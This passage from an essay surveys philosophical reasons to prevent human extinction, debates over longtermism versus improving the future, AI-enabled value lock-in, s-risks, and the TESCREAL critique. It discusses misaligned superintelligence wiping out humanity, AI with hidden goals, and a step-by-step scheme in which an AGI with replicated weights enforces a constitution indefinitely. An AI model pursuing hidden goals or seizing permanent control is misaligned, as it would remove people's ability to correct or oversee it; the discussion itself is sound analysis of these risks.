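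Scheffler admits that the evidence is thin. He offers conjectures about how people would react, and by "we" he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes. People facing the end might also find enough value in music, friendship and looking after one another to live lives as good as before, even if they had reason to lament it.

Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, so our descendants may have to choose between the two kinds of reason. If he is right, a parent's concern for her children is a more dependable reason to prevent extinction than the total value of the future.

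### Humanity as something worth keeping

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick contrasts two reasons to ensure that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other, which he develops, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake. The appropriate response is then to try to sustain humanity, as we would a great work of art. Frick attributes this value to capacities such as complex language, moral reasoning, art and science.

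Someone who values the tiger as a species has a reason to stop it from dying out, but no reason to breed as many tigers as possible. Similarly, Frick can accept that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself and still hold that the end of humanity would be a grave loss.

Of all these reasons, Frick's distinguishes most sharply between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone, because humanity survives the first. It would therefore support building the refuge for 10,000 people, which looked like poor value for money when only present lives counted, even if the occupants' descendants never numbered more than a few million.

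In *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, James Fanciullo objects that if we value humanity itself as well as the welfare of future lives, the two values will inevitably conflict. Suppose all future lives would be slightly worse than no life at all. Concern for welfare would favour letting humanity end, the value Frick places on humanity would favour continuing, and someone would have to decide how much misery humanity's survival is worth. This is a real problem for views like Frick's, though people who value anything besides welfare face similar conflicts.

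### If unborn people have no claim to exist

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a narrower conclusion in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four things that might make extinction wrong:

1. Millions of possible people would never get to live.
2. Rational life and civilisation would disappear.
3. People already alive would suffer or die.
4. People would go through psychological trauma.

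She tests these against contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can reject a principle, and they do so because of how it would affect them. This rules out the first two reasons, because people who will never exist cannot object, and the loss of civilisation in itself gives no particular person a complaint. So under this theory, if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, humanity would end without anyone having done wrong.

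Extinction by AI is very different because it would kill people who want to live. It would be wrong, on Finneron-Burns's account, for the reasons that make any killing wrong. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, classes such positions as equivalence views, which hold that extinction is bad only because of how it comes about. Further-loss views, such as Frick's, hold that it is also bad for some other reason.

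Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that neither Frick's nor Finneron-Burns's moral theory rules out claims by possible people. Following Parfit, they hold that existence can be *good* for a person even if it isn't *better* for her than never existing. If possible people have claims, the number of future lives matters, though Beard and Kaczmarek think such claims may be weaker than those of existing people.

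### Gambling with other people's lives

Jacob Coxon's accusation that the AI companies are gambling with our lives does not depend on how many people might die. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient who has refused treatment, and the operation has a 10% chance of killing her and a 90% chance of adding decades to her life. Even if the gamble is in her favour, the surgeon has no right to take it for her. AI developers who believe that their work has a 10% chance of killing everyone are in a similar position, but they are putting eight billion people at risk and have asked hardly any of them.

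Each person can make this complaint on her own behalf, and it would be just as strong if she were the only one in danger. Everyone who can make it already exists, so it doesn't depend on whether unborn people count morally. Unlike the longtermist argument, which applies equally to asteroids, it applies only to dangers that somebody creates.

An absolute right not to be put at risk would forbid too much. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and every airline endangers the people under its flight paths. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates anyone's rights. Most people accept road traffic because the risk is small, nearly everyone shares the benefits, and elected governments set the rules.

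AI does worse than driving on the first of these conditions. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident over ten years, and that risk comes from more than 200 million drivers. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is at least 100 times higher, and that risk comes from a handful of companies. Even explicit approval from Congress would do less to justify the risk from AI than government permission does for driving, because about 96% of the people exposed to it live outside the United States.

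The benefits of AI are harder to dismiss as a justification for the risk. Bostrom has argued that most people now alive would gain from accepting a considerable risk, and on some versions of contractualism, people cannot reasonably object to a risk that improves their overall prospects. The consent objection is stricter, because it requires that people actually agree to the risk, even if accepting it would be wise. A company also has a stronger defense if its participation lowers the risk to each person, for instance because less careful rivals would otherwise lead. But whether it does is an empirical question, and the company has a strong interest in believing that it does.

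If the objection succeeds, it gives developers a reason to stop and governments a reason to stop them, but it doesn't show that donors should choose AI safety over bednets. It also doesn't make extinction special, because someone who dies in a disaster that spares a few thousand others has the same complaint as someone who dies along with everyone else.

### How much sacrifice these reasons justify

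In comments on the forum version of Shulman and Thornley's chapter, Ord disputed their objection that the longtermist argument demands too much. He wrote that on many moral views it is especially bad for one's own generation to wipe out humanity, and that he saw no good argument that all these views demand too much. Someone who gives people equal weight whenever they live can still think there are limits to what a government may force on its citizens, just as someone who gives foreigners equal weight can. Ord's own proposals in *The Precipice* are modest. He estimated that the world spent less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on existential risks, and suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, perhaps to 1% in the longer term.

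Thornley answered that they had meant only the best-known argument, which relies on the enormous expected number of good lives. He agreed that other arguments need not be too demanding, but doubted that governments could use them to set a budget, because they don't establish how much a measure must reduce the risk per $1 billion to be worth funding.

This seems right about Burke and Frick, since no finance ministry can convert a debt to 10,000 generations into dollars per percentage point of extinction risk. But governments protect old buildings and endangered species without an agreed formula, and decide how much to spend through politics. Shulman and Thornley's scheme leaves room for this, because it counts whatever citizens are willing to pay for altruistic reasons, and a citizen persuaded by Burke might be willing to pay more.

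The extra reasons could matter most outside the United States. Ord noted that Britain has about a fifth as many people and, he thought, values each life at about a fifth as much, so the same package would be worth about a twenty-fifth as much there. On the cautious calculation, the benefit falls from $646 billion to about $26 billion, against a cost of up to $400 billion. Thornley replied that the assumptions were deliberately conservative and that countries could share the cost. On the more generous assumptions, where the benefits to the United States were over 20 times the costs, Britain acting alone would come close to breaking even.

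### If AI systems outlive us

Most of the catastrophes in *The Precipice* would leave nobody to carry on. AI might leave machines that keep doing science and perhaps have experiences of their own. Ord's definition allows for this. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. In the podcast, he said he would count digital beings as our heirs if they could fulfil humanity's potential, but not if they had very little value.

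The cosmic reason therefore loses much of its force if the machines are conscious and respond to moral reasons, because the universe would still contain such beings. Frick's reason might also lose force, since language, moral reasoning and science are not obviously limited to one species. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people, when pressed, think humanity is just all living humans. They seem to treat it almost as a corporate entity, independent of its parts. A university survives the gradual replacement of all its staff, so humanity might survive a gradual, voluntary handover to machines. It is much harder to say that a university survives if newcomers kill the staff and move into the buildings.

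Scheffler's reason depends on how the people left behind would feel about their successors. He thinks people want a future where they would still be socially at home, "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Machines that kept up human traditions might provide some of that, but a cancer researcher would still have no patients to cure. The reasons based on death and consent don't change. A person killed by an AI has lost her life even if the AI later does wonderful things.

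### A broader meaning of longtermism

In the same exchange with Thornley, Ord said he favours a broad definition of longtermism. If someone is deeply moved by the unbroken chain of generations and doesn't want to be part of the generation that breaks it, Ord is "inclined to say they are a longtermist too". The definition of longtermism as a priority on protecting future generations could also cover such a person, since it doesn't specify why those generations deserve protection.

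On the broad definition, nearly everyone who thinks extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves is a longtermist. The claim that only longtermists can think so is then close to true by definition, and we learn little from it about how people reach their views. The broad definition also includes people who reject the premise that made longtermism controversial. A follower of Frick or Burke can believe that the 10¹⁴ missing lives are no loss in themselves. She would have no reason to prefer 10,000 centuries of ten billion people to 10,000 centuries of one billion, and she wouldn't necessarily accept strong longtermism.

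So whether concern about AI depends on longtermism varies with the definition of longtermism, but only for people who think extinction involves some further loss. Someone who objects only because AI companies are risking her life without her permission isn't a longtermist on either definition.

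## The view that longtermists should look beyond extinction by AI

A longtermist can think that AI will probably not kill anyone and still worry about its effect on the far future. In March 2025, a participant in *Discussion Thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that recent language models made AI look easy to align but hard to govern. The participant feared that governments or companies might use obedient AI agents to trap humanity in a permanent dystopia.

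The thread was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), a debate about whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by increasing the value of the futures in which we survive. Five months later, MacAskill made a detailed case for taking the second option seriously in a series of essays for Forethought, a research organisation. He wrote two of them with Fin Moorhouse and a supplement with Philip Trammell.

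### Surviving and flourishing

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) divides the expected value of the long-run future into two factors. *Surviving* (S) is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the value of the best future it could feasibly achieve. A catastrophe leaves a future worth close to nothing, so the expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

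His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% for S and 10% for F.

1. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one.
2. Ending all existential risk would raise this to 1 × 0.1, or 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points.
3. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1, or 80%, a gain of 72 points.
4. The second problem is therefore 36 times as large as the first.

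Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating existential risk. In general, the shortfall in F is S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)] times as large a problem as existential risk. This ratio is nearly 10,000 if S is 99% and F is 1%, about two if S is 65% and F is 50%, and one whenever S and F are equal. Someone who put existential risk at 90% and F at 10% should therefore consider the two problems equally large.

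Preventing a catastrophe may be worth even less than these figures imply, because worlds that need saving tend to be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the expected F is only 1.9%. Ending existential risk would then add about 0.4 points to the value of the future instead of 2.

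MacAskill and Trammell then consider how neglected and how tractable each problem is. They expect society to spend much more on preventing catastrophes as the danger becomes clearer, because most people want to stay alive. The public reaction to Coxon's resignation in 2026 fits this. Hardly anyone is likely to demand that resources outside the solar system be used well. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two considerations roughly cancel out. They also estimate that flourishing is about 100 times greater in scale, so simply multiplying the figures makes it far better to work on. Yet they claim only that it is at least comparable to survival as a priority, and MacAskill relies more on judgement than on this arithmetic, since doubts about tractability keep him from confidently ranking flourishing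 first.

### Whether a good future would fall far short

The 10% figure for F needs defending, because a peaceful and prosperous future sounds more than a tenth as good as the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of many factors, so one serious moral error, such as mistreating digital minds, can lose most of the value even if everything else goes well. Smaller shortfalls also compound, so ten factors at 80% each give a total of only 11%.

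The figure also depends on whether twice as many happy lives are twice as good. During the debate week, Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, in which MacAskill described a "Common-sense Eutopia". In it, a very large and very happy population has ended war and restored the natural world, but stays in the solar system until the Sun dies in about five billion years. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² stars. If value rises in proportion to the resources people use, this future achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible.

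MacAskill finds that hard to believe, and he considers the gambles it would justify the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. If value instead has an upper limit, Common-sense Eutopia might be close to ideal. With F at 90% and S still at 80%, preventing catastrophe becomes the larger problem, by more than a factor of two. So a longtermist who doubts that ever larger populations keep adding value has more reason to focus on survival.

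### If the machines survive us

For the debate, the forum defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI. Moorhouse put the chance of this well below 1% this century, because he struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk at about 90% without an enforced global moratorium. He expected a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out the biosphere, and thought the AI would probably not count as life or matter morally. Some voters ignored the definition, and Tremlett later suggested that a takeover by AIs with no moral value should count as extinction.

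The definition matters because a common reason for concentrating on extinction does not apply neatly to AI. Many longtermists think that other effects fade and only extinction predictably lasts. But in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that AIs that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own. To think this bad for the far future, a longtermist has to judge that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason why someone could justifiably make that judgement but not one about whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. He is right that both are judgements about how good a civilisation would be, but the comparison seems a little hasty, since it may be much easier to rank a human future against one run by indifferent machines than to rank two human powers.

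He applies the same reasoning to human extinction from other causes. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and he gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos. On these guesses, preventing human extinction could be worth about 75% less than it first appears. In the symposium, Mogensen doubted that another species would develop anything like human technological culture. Even with the full 75% discount, Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious AI estimate would still be 1,000 times the bednet benchmark, down from 4,000 times.

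### How AI could make institutions last

Longtermists can do much besides preventing extinction only if some other effects last. Advanced AI could make that possible, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of society locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in society can still change, but only within a much smaller range of likely outcomes.

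MacAskill summarises how a government or coalition that dominated the world could preserve a constitution indefinitely.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them.
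4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the working versions have not drifted from their goals.

The last step would be like consulting James Madison about what the US Constitution means. Human institutions cannot do this, because founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. AI might also let rulers live indefinitely or choose the preferences of the people and machines that come after them. Two rival powers could use similar methods to enforce a treaty. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claimed them first might keep them.

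A world government that could at first hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure another 20, and then those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. In the symposium, he said that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

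The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He thinks permanent lock-in would require one power with stable values to impose its will everywhere, and he doubts there will be the sudden AI takeoff that might produce such a power. He adds that even this power would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, though a lock-in that lasted that long would still matter to a longtermist. Holden Karnofsky's argument that this is the most important century also relies on lock-in, but in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

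Deliberate lock-in also requires developers to solve alignment, because an AI with hidden goals would not preserve anyone's constitution. Most scenarios in which AI kills everyone require developers to fail at alignment. Someone who becomes more optimistic about alignment should therefore worry less about extinction, but might need to worry more about who will control the AI.

### Whether anyone can steer it

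A lasting effect is useful to a longtermist only if she can tell whether it will be good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, finds the arguments for persistence surprisingly strong but finds no evidence that the effects are predictably good or bad. For example, people who live forever might entrench their prejudices, or might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. MacAskill does argue that it would be clearly bad for one person to seize control of the world, because the sort of person who does so is unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic and would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

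In *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, David Manheim (2025) argued that preventing extinction is much more tractable than improving the long-run future, because researchers already know the most likely causes of extinction and have some ways of reducing them. He thought most attempts to improve the long-run future would plausibly help in some futures and harm in others, with no way to know which was more likely. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, replied that people could build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, which would then determine what happens. Manheim answered that this was AI alignment, which most people would consider closer to preventing existential risk.

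That exchange supports an objection from another forum user, jackva, that few projects predictably serve one aim rather than the other. Alignment research could serve both. Some work mainly serves one aim, such as preventing a coup by people who control well-aligned AI, or deciding what rights digital minds should have. But this work often needs new laws or international agreements, while a single company can pay for alignment research.

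Time may also be short. MacAskill and Trammell note that new fields take years to develop, so these especially neglected areas look relatively better if AGI is at least three years away. If Kokotajlo's forecast is right, there is little time for that. MacAskill and Trammell find some encouragement in the history of AI safety, which once looked so intractable that donors had almost nowhere to send money. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill accepts that the case "stands or falls" with the concrete actions available, and says nobody has vetted his suggestions deeply.

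### Lock-in without counting missing lives

Steering AI can matter even to people who think a smaller future population is no loss. In *Summary*, an overview of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley explains that helping to align superintelligence with the right values can make it less likely that the far future contains many bad lives. Many people with a person-affecting view still think it is bad to create a miserable person, so they can want to prevent people in the year 5000 from living under a permanent tyranny, whether or not that population is large.

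A voter in the forum's thread reached a similar conclusion by comparing numbers. The voter argued that preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die, whereas an astronomical number of later beings could live well or badly if we survive. The voter saw no value in ensuring that those later beings exist, but still gave them priority.

Thornley considers the aim important on all plausible moral views, but this may be too strong. The strictest person-affecting views count only people who will exist whatever we do. If even a shopping trip can change who is born, these views leave out nearly everyone in the year 5000. But if AI also ends ageing, some people alive today could still be living under a locked-in regime in the year 5000, and even the strictest views would give them full weight.

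### Preventing vast suffering

Some longtermists care about the far future mainly because of how much suffering it could contain. They call a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an *s-risk*. Such suffering might occur if people treated trillions of digital minds as they now treat livestock. A person with this concern has to believe that future suffering matters and that someone can predictably reduce it, but not that extra happy lives make the world better.

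A longtermist might not want to prevent extinction at all. One voter in the forum's thread thought that only reducing suffering matters, and so saw nothing bad in extinction itself. Another expected the far future to be bad on average and concluded that preventing extinction made the expected outcome worse. When someone asked why a person with this view shouldn't try to increase extinction risk, the answer was that doing so would break good rules, such as those against lying and killing people. Another participant noted that campaigning against work to prevent extinction would not break those rules.

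*Better Futures* mostly leaves out bad futures, although S × F assumes that surviving futures are good on average. Moorhouse explained in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) that he and MacAskill wanted a more focused argument and did not think such futures very unlikely. Leaving them out can affect the conclusion. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves between 4 and 10 times as much weight as happiness. Suppose survival brings a 90% chance of a happy future, worth 1, and a 10% chance of a future with as much suffering as the happy one has happiness. The expected value of survival is then 0.8 at equal weights and 0.5 if suffering counts 4 times as much. If it counts 10 times as much, the expected value is −0.1, and survival is bad on balance.

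MacAskill expects people to cause suffering less often than they miss chances to create something good. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and says many people who worry about them have therefore concluded that they are clueless about what would help. He suspects, without much certainty, that making good futures better is usually the higher priority.

### Longtermist projects beyond AI

Greaves and Tarsney review several other ways to improve the far future and ask whether each does more good than the best near-term spending. They are fairly optimistic about patient philanthropy, which is investing money so that altruists can spend it much later. At a return of 5% a year, $1 becomes about $17,000 in 200 years. Most donors prefer to do good sooner, so they probably save less than someone who cares equally about every period would want. A government might seize the money or trustees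 might misuse it, but Greaves and Tarsney think these risks lower the ideal amount of saving, though not to zero.

Greaves and Tarsney are less persuaded by the case for faster economic growth. If population and well-being on Earth eventually reach a limit, faster growth would bring people to that limit sooner without raising it. Space settlement could raise the limit, and starting earlier would raise it further, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. Longtermists could fund new propulsion technology, or legal frameworks that make settlement attractive to every country. Greaves and Tarsney think space settlement very likely adds to the projects that are better than near-term spending. Bostrom's reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" implies, however, that the prospect of settlement is mainly a reason to prevent extinction.

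Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about efforts to improve moral values and political institutions permanently. Vast numbers of people have tried this for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. No obvious mechanism makes a better constitution last the way extinction does, and nobody can estimate the benefits very objectively. They suggest that it may be reasonable to start by assuming that any given choice hardly affects the long run, and to revise that assumption only slightly in response to such weak evidence.

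An AGI that enforced a constitution would provide the missing mechanism. Advanced AI could therefore make work on institutions much more valuable to a longtermist, even if it posed no threat to human survival. But it could also make patient philanthropy less attractive. If AI transforms the economy in ten years, a fund earning 5% a year grows by only about 60% before then, and nobody knows who will own what afterwards.

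### What a longtermist loses by doubting AI

Someone who decides that AI will never be more than useful software can remain a longtermist, but with a weaker case. She loses AI safety as a cause, which Greaves and MacAskill's case depended on when they left out space settlement and digital minds. She also loses the main reason to expect institutions to last. She can still fund pandemic preparedness, patient philanthropy or space settlement. Her longtermism would therefore rely more heavily on space settlement or digital minds, or on some project whose cost-effectiveness Greaves and MacAskill did not estimate.

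A longtermist who expects AI to transform the world without killing anyone gives up less by looking beyond extinction. Her view also gives her reason to prevent a permanent tyranny or a civilisation full of suffering, since either could last as long as extinction. But she needs to know which efforts would make those outcomes less likely, and the evidence on that is weaker than the evidence that extinction is permanent.

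## The view that the pairing is an ideology, and what surveys show

Critics outside effective altruism often attribute both longtermism and fear of AI to one worldview, without asking whether either supports the other. They say this worldview is popular among rich people in Silicon Valley and also drives companies to build the AI that some of its followers fear. The best-known version of this argument is "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 article in First Monday by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist.

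### Seven ideologies and one acronym

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to turn humans into a superior "posthuman" species. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause an abrupt break in history, and cosmists expect people to merge with machines and spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

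*The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, Truthdig, 2023) explains how these ideas fit together. Their followers hope for a future of abundance and immortality, with trillions of posthumans living among the stars, and they see superintelligent AI as the most direct way to get there. As AI improved, some of them began to fear that it would destroy humanity and the utopia with it. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky want to stop developing it until someone knows how to control it. "Accelerationists" such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen think the danger is small and want to develop it faster. Gebru and Torres call the AI utopia and the AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. On this view, longtermists fear AI because it threatens the utopia they hope for.

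Some of Torres's evidence for this is good. In 2023 someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough should survive to form a viable reproductive population, because there would be "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". A person who counted only the living might also accept the deaths of nearly everyone to save the rest, if certain that AGI would kill everybody, but would have no reason to ask whether the survivors could reproduce.

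Torres takes the comparison further in a later essay, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* Yudkowsky also wants superintelligence eventually, once it is safe, so Torres considers his quarrel with the accelerationists a case of the "narcissism of small differences". The two sides may well have similar hopes for the year 3000, but they disagree sharply about the next ten years because Yudkowsky's side expects the accelerationists' plan to kill everyone.

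### Common origin

The critics claim that the ideas have a common origin, that the same money and influence sustain them, and that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does today. These three claims are easier to judge separately.

Gebru and Torres trace all of these ideologies back to eugenics. Early eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Some were also early transhumanists, such as Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres argue that new genetic technologies gave rise to a second wave of eugenics in the 1990s, and that the old prejudices survive in it, for instance in its preoccupation with IQ. They base their argument on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting and histories of eugenics.

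The more recent part of this history is largely undisputed. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement before he wrote "Astronomical Waste", and his institute at Oxford shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. That helps explain why the same people hold both beliefs, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligent AI would kill anyone. Similarly, Galton introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and his support for eugenics doesn't make correlations unreliable.

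An idea's origin can still matter when it shows that people would have believed the idea whether or not it was true. Torres suggests something like this, describing transhumanism as a secular religion invented by atheists who missed the meaning and hope of traditional religion. Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that. But if Torres is right, and some doomers believe in the apocalypse because they need a heaven and a hell, their confidence would be poor evidence of danger. A sceptic should instead look at the arguments themselves, or ask people who came to the subject by another route.

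It is also hard to say who belongs to the bundle. In the Truthdig article, a "TESCREAList" is anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. In the later essay, Torres requires a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that people ought to create one or more posthuman species, and says that some effective altruists don't qualify. An effective altruist who reads LessWrong and fears AI would count under the first definition, but under the second only if she also wanted posthumans to exist. The second definition is clearer, but it leaves out everyone who fears AI only because it might kill them and their children.

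Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the ideas as if they accepted all of them. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise most outsiders, such as that AI will make the future very strange very soon. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like believers in liberal democracy to a medieval peasant. But plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the many meanings of AGI, likewise warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

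Torres denies having claimed that all these people agree, but also writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A commenter on the essay, who like Torres offered no data, guessed that the true figure was 5% to 10% of adults there, and under 20% of people who work for technology companies.

Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest critics, is a counterexample to the idea that only longtermists have these fears. As Brennan notes, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate. Torres therefore agrees with many doomers, at least for now, about what should happen to AI research.

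### Money and influence

Torres focuses on these ideologies because their followers are powerful. In an interview with Midlane (2025), *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres said the world is full of bizarre and dangerous ideas, but most have so little influence that people can ignore them. Gebru and Torres list eight current or former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz, who they say have together put tens of billions of dollars into these ideologies.

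Some of the people who warn about AI have ties to the people who build it. The investor Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Thiel also invested in DeepMind, and Torres says the Singularity Summit, a conference Thiel founded with Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, made this possible. People who believed that AI could transform the world therefore helped start the race to build it, and some of them now want to stop that race.

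But the eight billionaires want different things. Andreessen, who is on the list, calls developing AI a moral obligation, while Moskovitz funds work on making it safe. Their spending is evidence that rich people take the technology seriously, and it funds both sides of the argument about extinction.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, gives a more specific example of influence. It describes a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy, the foundation Moskovitz funds, placed a policy adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This would worry anyone who thinks private foundations shouldn't pay for staff in a senator's office. The example would be stronger evidence of influence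 if Müller and Spielkamp could say what the adviser recommended, or what Heinrich would otherwise have done. Brennan's general answer to such complaints is that every social movement raises money and tries to get its people into government.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the issue of First Monday in which Gebru and Torres published, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science journals (interviewed in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they are right, agreement among computer scientists is weaker evidence than it seems. The direction of the bias on extinction is less clear, because an industrialist could gain from making AI sound powerful but lose from making it sound deadly.

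Müller and Spielkamp think the fear of extinction serves companies' interests. In their view, companies keep their profits if superintelligence stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it kills everyone. Meanwhile, companies can publish safety research and avoid responsibility for the damage their products do now. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a short statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, similarly accuses the movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

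This is a fair criticism of a company that talks about extinction while building the AI that might cause it, but not of people who want the company to stop. A ban on training larger models would cost AI companies more than almost any rule about bias or privacy.

### How the people who warn about AI argue

The best-known case for such a ban is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that developers can't choose what goals a modern AI ends up with, because developers train it until it performs well and don't write its goals by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to pursue goals that have little to do with human welfare, and to use up what people need to live in the process. They conclude that governments must agree to stop anyone from building one.

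As with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a reader can accept or reject every step of the book's argument without a view on future generations. Torres may still be right about what Yudkowsky hopes for, but those hopes are not a premise of the book. Someone who finds digital immortality repellent has just as much reason to worry if the premises are true.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, turned to AI extinction risk late in their academic careers. In a BBC interview in December 2024, Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Bengio has explained his change of mind by talking about his children and grandson. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, with no mention of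 future generations.

Surveys of AI researchers include more people outside the movement. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. The median was 10% for a question about such an outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. Nobody knows how many of these researchers are longtermists, and the wording combines extinction with outcomes that leave people alive. But one small philosophical movement seems unlikely to explain why half of them gave a figure of at least 5%.

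Müller and Spielkamp object that such answers are only personal judgements, much as Gold objected to Hubinger's estimate. That is a reason to distrust the exact figures, but it doesn't show that the respondents are longtermists.

Brennan adds that people worried about AI generally expect it within decades and don't base their lives on one chance in a billion of saving countless digital minds. Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is factual, because people who think AI could cause extinction in 30 years will worry about AI, while those who don't will worry more about climate change. Brennan even argues that longtermism should make people care more about the climate, since Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at one in a thousand. But later in the same essay, Brennan says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should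 look like. These two accounts of the disagreement contradict each other, and the first seems closer to the truth, at least for people who don't have a utopia in mind.

### AlgorithmWatch's objections to the method

Müller and Spielkamp accept what they call longtermism's "valid moral claim" that future individuals matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world. But they object, for several reasons, to the methods longtermists use to set priorities.

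One criticism from Müller and Spielkamp is that discussion of AGI is deterministic. They say people often treat AGI's arrival as a given and ask only how to align it, when citizens could instead ask what kinds of AI they want and who should build them. Their example of the pessimistic version is Yudkowsky's 2023 article calling for a shutdown of AI development. But the example fits poorly, because nobody would campaign to stop something they considered inevitable. The criticism fits people who plan only for AGI's arrival much better.

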